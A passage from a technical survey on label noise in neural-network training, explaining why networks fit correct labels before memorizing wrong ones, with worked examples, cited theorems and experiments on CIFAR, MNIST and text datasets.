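| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.59 |

All the predictions first rise towards 0.6, so the network initially classifies the mislabeled examples correctly. The predictions for these examples peak at about 0.53, then fall and cross zero at t = 0.47. By t = 5, the network has fitted nearly every label as given.

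The prediction for the new example hardly changes during memorization. After the fast phase, predictions are still 0.4 below the label for each of the 800 clean examples and 1.6 above it for each of the 200 mislabeled ones. Before multiplying by the overlap of 0.1, their effects on the new example are +320 and −320, so they cancel, and they keep canceling as the residuals shrink. Late memorization alone therefore produces no hump in test error in this setup. There is no spillover, which would require a new input to resemble some mislabeled examples more closely than it resembles the rest of the class.

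The advantage of the shared features depends on the number of similar examples. With ten examples instead of 1,000, the network would learn the shared features only twice as fast as the individual ones, so its predictions for mislabeled examples would move towards the wrong label from the start. With these overlaps and 20% noise, the correct label has an initial advantage on a mislabeled example only if the class has at least 17 examples.

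The example does not predict timing well. When the fast phase is much shorter than the slow one, the prediction for a mislabeled input crosses zero at about t = ln(2 − 2δ), so memorization should happen earlier with more noise. But Baygorrea and Gomes's networks took longer to memorize half of the wrong labels at higher noise rates. Those networks used cross-entropy, ten classes and the Adam optimizer, any of which could explain the difference.

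### A proof for linear classifiers

In the worked example, the two phases follow from overlaps chosen in advance. Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) that the two phases also occur in a linear classifier trained on random data. The paper is better known for early-learning regularization, the training method that the proof inspired.

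The inputs are points in p dimensions, in two clusters centered at v and −v, where v has length 1. Each coordinate has Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of σ. With probability Δ, a random label replaces the true one. Half of these replacements are correct, so the noise rate δ is Δ/2. The classifier starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss.

The theorem applies when σ is below some constant that depends on Δ, and when p and the number of examples n both grow without limit while p/n stays between 1 − δ and 1. With probability approaching 1, training then goes through the following stages:

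- At the start, the classifier predicts the true class for at most 50.01% of the mislabeled examples, which is about chance.
- During the early phase, each update has a cosine similarity of at least 1/6 with v, the direction that best separates the clusters. A random direction in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.
- By the end of this phase, accuracy on the mislabeled examples, scored against their true labels, exceeds 99.99%. The residuals of the clean examples have shrunk on average, and those of the mislabeled ones have grown.
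- With unlimited training, the classifier fits every given label.

The reasoning resembles that of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin. At first, all residuals have similar sizes, so the gradient is roughly an average over the examples, and the clean majority determines its direction. As the classifier improves, the clean examples lose influence and the remaining gradient increasingly points in directions unrelated to v. The lower limit on p/n ensures enough such directions for a linear boundary to separate the data exactly as labeled.

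The result holds for a linear model, so a model needs neither depth nor learned features to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Unlike the argument from exactly opposite gradients, the result also covers the eventual memorization. But its last part concerns only the training labels, so it doesn't imply that test error rises.

The theorem also applies only when the number of dimensions is almost as large as the number of examples, and it does not give a usable value for how small σ must be. Liu, Razavian and colleagues write out the proof for noise rates up to 25% and say it extends easily to higher rates. Their simulation of the linear model, with 50 examples in 100 dimensions and 40% of the labels flipped, showed the same two phases, but it falls outside the theorem's conditions because it has more dimensions than examples.

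The residuals of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise showed the same shift as in the linear model. Clean examples had more influence early in training, and mislabeled ones dominated later. This suggests that the shift also happens in deep networks, but the proof does not cover them.

### Wrong labels require larger parameter changes

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a similar result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights, trained with squared loss. The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size. All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, but a class can contain several clusters.

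The theorem limits the share of wrong labels in each cluster, not just in the whole dataset. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and the share can be at most one eighth of the smallest gap between any two of these numbers. With two classes at −1 and 1, the limit is 25%. With ten classes, the smallest gap is at most 2/9, so the limit is at most 2.8%.

A wide enough network learns to predict the correct class for every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and for any new input within the clusters. The number of steps this takes is at most proportional to K, leaving aside factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are. The required width depends on the number and arrangement of the clusters, but not on the number of examples.

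The proof uses the network's Jacobian, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output for each training example. Each singular value of this matrix corresponds to a pattern of predictions, and training can change the pattern faster when the value is larger. With tightly clustered inputs, the correct labels lie mostly along the fast-changing patterns, because whole clusters share a label, while isolated wrong labels within a cluster lie mostly along the slow-changing ones. The two-speed example is a simple case, since for squared loss the speed is the square of the singular value.

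Li and colleagues computed the Jacobian's singular values for a network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of them were larger than a tenth of the largest. If the Jacobian stayed constant, the network would learn the patterns with smaller singular values less than a hundredth as fast as the fastest pattern, which is similar to the gap in the example. The distribution of singular values was similar before and after training. But we cannot tell from the singular values alone how much of the correct labeling lies along the fast patterns. In the theorem, that follows from the tight clusters.

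To fit two nearby inputs that have different labels, a network has to turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. In a second theorem, Li and colleagues proved that this requires the weights to change by an amount at least roughly proportional to the label gap divided by the distance between the inputs. Halving the distance between a mislabeled example and a clean neighbor therefore roughly doubles the minimum change. The early phase needs only a limited change, which explains why stopping early can prevent memorization.

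Their experiments are consistent with this account. A convolutional network trained on 3,000 MNIST images ended up farther from its initial weights when more of the labels were wrong. In another test on MNIST, they replaced half of the training labels with random digits and stopped training early. The network's predictions for the training images matched the true labels almost 100% of the time. After 200 epochs, a network of the same kind had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on new images.

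### When the features also change

The proofs so far cover linear models or networks that stay close to their initial parameters. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units change substantially as they learn. The task is to predict a number y that depends on a high-dimensional random input x only through one unknown direction u:

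y = φ(u · x) + noise

The network has one layer of m hidden units. To predict well, it has to turn these units towards u, and this is a simple form of feature learning. Training minimizes squared loss in continuous time, as in the two-speed example.

When the output weights start small, the analysis predicts that the network learns u within a time that does not increase with m. Training and test error fall together in this phase, reaching the noise level in the simplest case. Training error then declines slowly while test error stays about the same. At a time of order m or later, the network begins to fit the noise and test error rises. By the end, training error approaches zero and the hidden units have lost almost all their alignment with u, a change that Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

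The delay occurs because a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its output weights have an average size of order √m. If they start small, they take a long time to grow that large, and the network can learn u in the meantime. Starting with output weights of order √m shortens or removes the feature-learning phase and leads to higher test error.

In this analysis, wider networks begin overfitting later, contrary to the intuition that a larger network should overfit sooner. But the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, so the analysis does not show that widening a network on a fixed dataset would delay overfitting.

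Most of these results rely on an approximation from statistical physics that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. The approximation agreed well with simulations of two-layer networks trained with SGD. The rigorous results are weaker. Montanari and Urbani proved that, for small initial output weights, the gap between training and test error stays small until a time of at least order m^(1/4), whereas the approximation predicts order m.

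The noise also differs from that in the other proofs. It adds a random amount to a numerical answer instead of changing a class. Memorization harms predictions for new inputs in this setting, but not in the two-speed example, where the features stay fixed.

Theories based on fixed features may overstate the harm from memorization in deeper networks. One version of the cats-and-dogs experiment in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* used squared loss, with 5,600 clean images and 1,400 with random labels. After reaching their best performance, some architectures deteriorated less than a network with frozen features or a two-layer convolutional network.

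### Assumptions that real data break

The proofs for classification with wrong labels differ in how much they assume examples of a class have in common. Liu, Razavian and colleagues assume only a weak shared direction, and two examples of a class can lie much farther apart than the two cluster centers do. Li and colleagues assume tight clusters. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that Li and colleagues' theorem needs at least 1/δ clean examples in almost the same place as each mislabeled one, where δ is the fraction of wrong labels. At 20% noise, that means at least five clean examples. Real datasets often don't meet this condition.

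Their own argument requires less, but it still depends on similarity within classes. An image of an overturned truck seen from below may have little in common with the other truck images in a dataset. Even if it is labeled correctly, those images do little to help the network fit it, so the network may fit it no sooner than a mislabeled image.

The proofs also assume that wrong labels are spread fairly evenly among similar inputs. In Liu, Razavian and colleagues' model, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and Li and colleagues limit the share of wrong labels in each cluster. But annotators' mistakes tend to concentrate on particular kinds of input, such as blurred photos. When most of a group of similar inputs share a wrong label, the same mechanism favors that label over the correct one, even if only 5% of all labels are wrong.

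Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin further assume that ∇h keeps its direction during training, an assumption that holds only for infinitely wide networks. It is most plausible early on, before the parameters have changed much. Kubo and colleagues' measurements indicate that the internal activations for clean and mislabeled images of the same class move apart later in training. The gradients for these images would then no longer cancel as the argument requires.

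Modular addition is a more extreme exception, because changing either number by 1 changes the answer, so similar inputs rarely have the same label. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the first full-batch updates lowered the loss on both clean and mislabeled examples. If the clean gradients had outweighed opposite gradients from the mislabeled examples, the loss on the mislabeled examples would have risen.

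The paper attributes the reversal partly to full-batch training. It also reports that wrong labels briefly led on MNIST, where similar inputs usually share a label. That lead was about as large as chance would produce, so it does not show whether full-batch training can reverse the order on such data. The argument of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin predicts no reversal there, because it applies to full-batch training. It extends to small batches only if most examples in each batch are clean.

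## Hard examples and systematic errors that upset the order

Early in training, a network fits the labels that agree with the labels of similar examples, whether or not they are correct. When wrong labels are scattered at random, the labels that agree are mostly the correct ones. But when annotators repeat a mistake on many similar inputs, the network learns those wrong labels early. It also learns a correct label later if the input has few others like it.

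### When most of a subgroup has the same wrong label

Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar blurred photos of trucks, and annotators labeled 60 of them "automobile". As in the earlier example of 100 similar inputs, the initial contributions are 30 and 20 units, but the larger one now favors the wrong label. The network therefore learns early to label blurred trucks "automobile". To fit the 40 correct labels, it has to memorize those photos one by one.

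Blurred trucks also share features with sharp ones, whose correct labels push the other way. The two-speed example can include this. Let 900 of the 1,000 training examples be clean, with the label +1. The other 100 form a subgroup in which 60 examples have the wrong label −1, so the overall noise rate is only 6%. Any two examples still have an overlap of 0.1, except that two members of the subgroup have an overlap of 0.5 because of the features they share. Each example's unique features again add 1 to its overlap with itself. The predictions for the subgroup are then:

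| Time t | Clean example | Mislabeled example | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.51 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.17 |

The network first classifies the subgroup correctly, using what it has learned about the whole class. At about t = 0.05, it starts to predict the wrong label for the mislabeled examples, roughly nine times sooner than for the randomly mislabeled examples in the original version. Between about t = 0.07 and t = 0.18, it also misclassifies the clean members of the subgroup. It eventually memorizes the clean members' labels but continues to misclassify new members. If only 40 of the 100 labels were wrong, the prediction for a new member would settle at about +0.22, a correct classification. With these overlaps, a wrong majority within the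 subgroup is enough to make the network misclassify new members, even though 94% of all labels are correct.

Learning such a rule is not strictly memorization, which makes memorization harder to measure. Baygorrea and Gomes warn that under instance-dependent noise, their measure of memorization may also count patterns the network has learned from the noise.

### Errors by human annotators

To study real mistakes, the researchers behind *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 image, and one worker labeled each CIFAR-100 image. Comparing their answers with the original labels gave these noise rates:

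| Dataset | Label used | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | majority choice of the three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random | one worker's choice | about 18% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | a wrong choice, if any worker made one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N, coarse | one of 20 broad classes | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | one of 100 classes | 40.20% |

Some of these errors are defensible. For example, CIFAR-100 labels a photo of a man holding a flatfish as "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

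The workers made systematic mistakes. They often confused trucks with automobiles and snakes with worms. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. When the researchers divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of visually similar images, the groups had clearly different patterns of error.

They then created synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes, but chose at random which images of each class to mislabel. This isolates the effect of which images are mislabeled. A ResNet-34 trained with the standard method on the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels reached a test accuracy of 77.69%, and it scored 9.00 percentage points higher when trained on the synthetic version. For the fine CIFAR-100N labels, the difference was only 1.20 points.

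The researchers also report that networks memorize human errors more easily than synthetic ones. They count an image as memorized when the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. High confidence does not establish that the network relied on features unique to the image, so we would also expect this result if the network learned some of the workers' mistakes as general patterns. They offer a related explanation, that people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images.

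Evidence on timing is clearer for text. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained language model to find names in 5,885 sentences from news articles and classify them as people, places, organizations or other entities. They used one nearly error-free set of labels and six noisy sets, with noise rates from 5.5% to 45.6% and errors made by experts, crowd workers, automatic rules or a large language model. For each noisy set, they also made a simulated version with similar rates of confusion between labels.

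The researchers trained a model for 100 epochs and, after each one, compared its predictions for the training sentences with both the given and the correct labels. They used the F1 score, which falls when a model misses names or marks names that are not there. With one set of crowd labels, a model that made only correct predictions would score 100 against the correct labels and 84.7 against the given ones.

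With simulated errors, the model's predictions at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the given ones, as the usual order implies. With real errors, they agreed more with the given labels throughout training. The model eventually fitted the given labels almost perfectly in both cases. Tänzer and colleagues used simulated errors when they found the three phases in BERT, so the phases may not appear with real errors.

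The real errors were more plausible than the simulated ones, and the model repeated them on new text. In one example, a crowd worker marked "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation marked "Grand Prix" as one. The model did poorly on test names that were mislabeled in the real training data. With simulated errors at the two lowest noise rates, it did nearly as well on names mislabeled in training as on names labeled correctly.

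After the standard 10 epochs, the average test score was 74.4 with real errors and 76.9 with simulated ones, even though every simulated set had a slightly higher noise rate. The exception was the labels from automatic rules, where the model did better with the real errors. Using correct test labels to choose the best epoch raised the average over all the real label sets, including the clean one, by only 0.6 points. There was little sign that scores peaked early and then fell sharply.

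Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, also found little or no early peak in test accuracy when the wrong labels came with images from the web. They searched Google Images for the classes in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars, and had three to five people check each result. They then replaced up to 80% of the original training images with search results that didn't match their label. Test accuracy fell much less by the end of training with these images than with random wrong labels, which left it well below its peak, especially at high noise rates. On Stanford Cars, the web images hardly lowered it at all from its peak.

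Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn patterns first from such data. But the lack of a peak in test accuracy is only indirect evidence about the order in which networks learn. Many of the mislabeled images show things outside the dataset's classes, so fitting them may lower test accuracy less than fitting a truck labeled "automobile".

### Correct labels that are learned late

An unusual but correctly labeled image, such as the overturned truck described earlier, may take as long to fit as a mislabeled one. Other correctly labeled images are hard because they look like a different class. A label that the network learns late is therefore not necessarily wrong.

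In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) recorded when a network had first predicted each image's given label for a set number of epochs in a row. They ranked 45,000 training images from earliest learned to latest. About 18,000 (40%) were mislabeled. The table shows the share of mislabeled images among those learned last.

| Dataset and type of noise | Last 15,000 images | Last 5,000 images |
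|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 96.39% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 78.51% | 99.30% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 94.63% | 98.86% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 78.22% | 91.76% |

Under uniform noise, almost all of the images learned last were mislabeled. With instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, however, about 3,300 of the last 15,000 images learned were correctly labeled. Loss was a poorer guide than learning order to which images were mislabeled. In the same setting, only 42.56% of the 5,000 images with the highest loss were mislabeled, barely more than in the whole dataset.

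The 40% noise rate also makes late learning look like a more reliable sign of a wrong label than it would be in a cleaner dataset. Suppose a network learns the mislabeled examples late, along with another 10% of the data that is correctly labeled but unusual. At a noise rate of 40%, four in five of the late examples are mislabeled. At 5%, only one in three is, and a rule that removed every late example would discard twice as many correct labels as wrong ones.

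Yuan and colleagues also looked at mislabeled images that their method failed to remove because the network had learned them too early. These images tended to resemble typical members of the wrong class. Their average rank in the learning order was about 22,300 out of 45,000 with the wrong labels and about 28,500 after Yuan and colleagues corrected them, so the network learned the correct labels later. Some of this shift could be a selection effect, since they chose images whose wrong labels the network had learned early. But 28,500 is late for correctly labeled images, since only about 27,000 of the 45,000 were originally clean. The label noise was uniform, so even a random wrong label can agree better with similar images than the correct one does.

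### Why rare examples still matter

Stopping training before the network fits any late examples means losing a few rare cases. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can lower accuracy a lot. He treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but a class often has a long tail of rare ones, many with a single example in the training data.

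Some subgroups have only one example in the training data. If a learning algorithm cannot infer that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorize the label to classify the subgroup correctly in future. This is useful for some subgroups, but others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example each, so if it avoids memorizing the useless examples, it will also miss the useful ones.

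Feldman first works this out for data without wrong labels, where each subgroup has one label:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ is the share of future data that we should expect from a subgroup that appeared exactly once among n training examples. If α is the frequency of a subgroup, then

τ = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

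where E is the average over the possible frequencies. The factor α · (1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the probability of seeing the subgroup exactly once, so τ is an average of α that gives more weight to frequencies at which this is likely.

As an example, Feldman takes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, with the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subgroup. Fitting none of these would add about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error (Feldman gives about 7). With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

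The argument extends to data with wrong labels. Fitting a single example still lowers the expected error as long as its given label is more likely to be correct than any other label. The best strategy includes memorizing some wrong labels, because the algorithm can't distinguish them from the correct labels of rare subgroups. But when a subgroup has many training examples, the other examples can reveal the correct label, and memorizing a wrong one may raise the expected error.

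In later experiments on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that the memorized examples were a mix of mislabeled examples, outliers and correctly labeled but unusual ones. Removing the memorized examples from the training data noticeably reduced test accuracy. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, describes mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare subgroups as statistically indistinguishable during training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

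Feldman's theorem concerns accuracy after training, not when a network learns each example. It also assumes that the rest of the data provide little information about a rare subgroup. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well such results apply to typical datasets, and that memorization may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

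### The effect of pretraining

A pretrained network starts with features learned from other data. If these features already group inputs by true class, correct labels should have a larger early advantage over wrong ones, and fewer examples should be hard. But the same features could also help the network recognize the kinds of input that annotators tend to mislabel, and so learn the annotators' mistakes sooner.

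Pretraining often improves accuracy on noisy data. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch, using labels from simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on the image. On CIFAR-10 and on photos of cats and dogs, the pretrained networks were more accurate and tended to lose less accuracy as the noise rate rose. Pretraining did not help on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of microscope images of tissue, probably because features learned from everyday photos are less useful for such images.

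Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved test accuracy with both random and web errors. They averaged the best test accuracy during training over ten noise rates from 0% to 80%. On Stanford Cars, this average rose from 53.8% to 70.0% with random wrong labels and from 77.7% to 82.4% with wrong web images. The gains on Mini-ImageNet were larger, but its classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned them from mostly correct labels. Among seven pretrained architectures, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better after fine-tuning on noisy data.

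These comparisons measure test accuracy, so they don't show whether pretraining changes the order in which a network fits correct and wrong labels. A pretrained network could be more accurate simply because it starts with better features. Noisy labels can also damage those features during fine-tuning. To prevent this, the method in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (Ahn, 2023) first trains only the final classifier, and adjusts the rest of the network after reducing the share of wrong labels.

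The most direct evidence on order comes from Merdjanovska and colleagues. Their pretrained model learned the correct labels first when the errors were simulated, but not when they were real. A randomly initialized model also fit real errors immediately, so real errors upset the order with or without pretraining. The experiments covered only one task, name recognition, and do not show whether pretraining made the model fit real errors sooner or later.

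## How fitting wrong labels raises test error

Memorizing a wrong label changes a network's answer for one training example. Test error rises only if the network's answers for unseen inputs change too. Spillover is the effect of a memorized wrong label on predictions for similar inputs. The two-speed example had no spillover because each new input resembled all the training examples equally. Real inputs resemble some training examples more than others. If a new photo of a truck most resembles a training photo of a truck mislabeled "automobile", the network may label the new photo "automobile" too.

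### An example with nearest neighbors

Suppose two classes are perfectly separable, and the training examples nearest to any new input all belong to its true class. Each training label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. A simple classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. It fits every training label, including the wrong ones, because each training example is its own nearest neighbor. Its error on new inputs is 20%, the chance that the neighbor it copies has a wrong label.

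Another classifier takes a majority vote among the 15 nearest training examples. It fails only when at least eight of their labels are wrong:

error = Σ C(15,k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(15−k), summed over k from 8 to 15

This comes to about 0.4%. The vote also fits very few of the wrong labels. A mislabeled training example contributes only one of the 15 votes on its own label, so the wrong label wins only if at least seven of the other 14 are wrong too, which happens about 1.2% of the time. Both classifiers use the same noisy data, but only the one that fits the wrong labels individually has a high test error.

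Early in training, a network acts somewhat like the vote, because its updates combine the effects of many similar examples. After memorization, it may act more like the copying rule, but it doesn't have to. It could fit a mislabeled example and change its predictions in only part of the surrounding region. Call the inputs that have a given training example as their nearest neighbor the neighborhood of that example. If each wrong label captures a share s of its neighborhood, then

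test error ≈ 0.2 · s

With s = 1, this gives the same 20% as the copying rule, and with s = 0.1 it gives 2%. If s were close to zero, a network could memorize every wrong label without visibly raising test error. This is only an illustration. In a real network, classes overlap, neighborhoods depend on the learned features, and s can differ between examples and change during training.

### How far wrong labels reach in trained networks

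Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found a case in which s was close to 1. They divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labeled a random 30% of the training cats as objects, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a wide residual network until it fitted every training label. It classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals hardly changed. No training label identified an image as a cat, so the network had learned on its own which animals were similar.

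Since 70% of the training cats had the correct label, a vote among many cats would have classified nearly all test cats correctly. A network that stopped training early did not reproduce the 30% error rate. Neither did a fully connected network, which cannot tell cats from dogs well enough to treat them differently. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that nearest-neighbor classifiers reproduce error rates in this way, and they suspect that networks also rely on nearby training examples. But their experiment compares error rates and does not trace individual test errors to particular mislabeled cats.

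One might expect more training data to solve the problem. It does not help the copying rule, because a closer neighbor is just as likely to have a wrong label. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found the same for networks that fit all their training labels. They distinguish three outcomes as the training set grows:

- In benign overfitting, test error approaches the lowest achievable value.
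- In tempered overfitting, it settles above that value but below the error of guessing.
- In catastrophic overfitting, it becomes as bad as guessing.

On a two-class version of MNIST, they trained the same fully connected architecture either for one epoch or until it fitted every label. As the training set grew, the test error of the one-epoch network approached zero despite the wrong labels. The error of the network that fitted every label settled above zero, which is tempered overfitting. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of label noise eventually added about one point of test error, again as if s were 1. They could not explain why the ratio was so close to one.

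In theory, the effect is smaller when the network predicts a number instead of a class. Mallinar and colleagues used kernel regression, which describes infinitely wide networks, to derive an excess squared error of about σ²/d for ReLU networks trained without regularization. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training targets, and d is the dimension of the space in which the inputs vary. With ten dimensions, spillover would add a tenth of the noise variance to the squared error. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives what may be the first rigorous proof of tempered overfitting for nonlinear networks, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves it for networks whose weights take only two values.

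Mallinar and colleagues also tracked test error during training on a regression task. The correct answer was always 1, and they added random noise with a variance of 1 to the training targets. Test error quickly came close to its minimum. It began to rise when training error fell below the noise variance, which a network can achieve only by fitting noise, and kept rising for the rest of training.

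Noise also leaves fewer correct labels to learn from. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (Lin and Bradic, 2021) measured this effect separately by training one ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise and another on only the clean examples. At 20% noise, test accuracy was 82.3% with all the examples and 91.3% with only the clean ones. At 60% noise, it was 51.3% and 88.0%. Halving the clean examples from 80% to 40% of the dataset therefore lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, and most of the lost accuracy came from the wrong labels.

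The nine-point difference at 20% noise gives s = 0.45, well below the value in the cat experiment. Even 0.45 may overstate the effect of memorization, because wrong labels can also interfere with learning before the network memorizes them.

### Opposing gradients

Fitting wrong labels may also interfere with fitting correct ones. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for this interference in a ResNet-9 trained with SGD for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% uniform label noise. They report that the network memorized the wrong labels mainly between epochs 10 and 30. The exact period is uncertain, because they also report that accuracy on the mislabeled examples was below 20% until epoch 30.

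Maini and colleagues computed the average gradient of the clean examples and of the mislabeled examples for each layer at every epoch. For most of epochs 10 to 30, the cosine similarity between the two averages was below −0.75 in all layers. The mislabeled examples made up a tenth of the data, but their total gradient was about as large as that of the clean examples, so the two totals largely canceled.

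A negative cosine means that a small step of gradient descent on one group alone raises the loss on the other. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorizing wrong labels may not be benign. But the cosine compares gradients on training examples, and those gradients can oppose each other without harming test predictions. The combined gradient is the sum of the two groups' gradients, so whenever it is close to zero, they must be nearly equal and opposite.

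The two-speed example shows how weak the inference is. After the fast phase, the residuals of the 800 clean examples are proportional to 0.4 and those of the 200 mislabeled ones to −1.6. The shared features contribute 0.1 · 320² = 10,240 to the squared length of each group's gradient. The unique features add 800 · 0.4² = 128 for the clean group and 200 · 1.6² = 512 for the mislabeled one. The similarity is therefore

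cosine = −10,240 / √(10,368 · 10,752) ≈ −0.97

It stays at this value throughout memorization, yet the prediction for a new example does not move.

Maini and colleagues have stronger evidence from an experiment that removes memorized labels after training. They kept some of the network's units active for every example and tied small sets of the remaining units to individual examples. An example's own set was active only when the network trained on that example. Switching off all the tied units afterwards had these effects:

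| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after | Clean training accuracy, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3%, 3.1% | 99.9%, 90.8% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100%, 0.1% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 99.6%, 1.4% | 99.9%, 95.8% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

Removing the memorized labels from the network raised its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points. This is a net gain, since the network also forgot some correct labels, mostly those of unusual or ambiguous images. On SVHN, the same intervention barely changed test accuracy. These networks were designed to store memorized labels in separate units, so the results may not carry over to networks in which the same units store both wrong labels and general patterns.

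### Features and final predictions

Wrong labels could raise test error by damaging the features a network computes, or the way it turns good features into a class. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in very wide networks in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the noise rate.

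Their measure, information imbalance, compares two representations of the same N images, A and B. For each image, one finds its nearest neighbor in A and then ranks that neighbor by its distance from the image in B, starting from zero for the closest. The imbalance is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B)

A value near 0 means that neighbors in A are also neighbors in B. If the two representations are unrelated, the value is about 1.

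Umar and colleagues applied this to 2,000 test images. As width increased, the imbalance between the last hidden layers of networks trained with clean and noisy labels fell towards zero in both directions, so moderate noise had hardly changed which images were close together in that layer. But even two wide networks trained on the same noisy labels from different starting points differed in which images were close together in the ten output values that determine the predicted class. The hidden layer also predicted these outputs less well than in networks trained on clean labels. In those wide networks, spillover therefore seems to arise mainly in the step from the last hidden layer to the outputs. If so, a new output layer trained on correct labels should recover much of the lost accuracy.

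The similar hidden layers also have a less encouraging interpretation. Umar and colleagues suggest that the features of very wide networks come to resemble those of a network with random hidden weights. Enough random features can support almost any classification. Noise may leave such features intact because training depends on them less. When all the labels were random, the learned features were worse than random ones, which resembles the feature unlearning that Montanari and Urbani predict.

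In this study, double descent appears as network width increases, not over training time, so the study does not show when the final step deteriorates. It also does not show that the output layer stores the wrong labels. When Maini and colleagues replaced the final layers of trained networks with versions from earlier epochs, the networks still reproduced most of the wrong labels.

### Why a lower learning rate can set off memorization

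Training schedules often cut the learning rate by a factor of ten once or twice. Lin and Bradic trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs with 20% of the labels flipped, and cut the rate at epochs 75 and 90. Test accuracy stopped improving around epoch 20 and began to fall around epoch 40, as the network memorized wrong labels. The first cut then made the network memorize them much faster.

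A high enough learning rate can almost entirely prevent a network from memorizing wrong labels. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) compares constant rates of 0.02 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with added label noise over 120 epochs. Test accuracy at 0.02 was high early on and then gradually declined, while at 0.2 it stayed high. In a longer run that started at 0.2 and cut the rate by a factor of ten after epochs 200 and 400, the network had fitted the wrong labels by the end, even at a noise rate of 90%. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that at a constant rate of 0.1, training loss fell on clean examples but remained high on mislabeled ones.

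A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that fitting one wrong label requires a parameter w to stay close to a value w*. Each update pulls w towards w*, while the other examples in the batches add random disturbances ε:

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηλ · (w(t) − w*) + η · ε(t)

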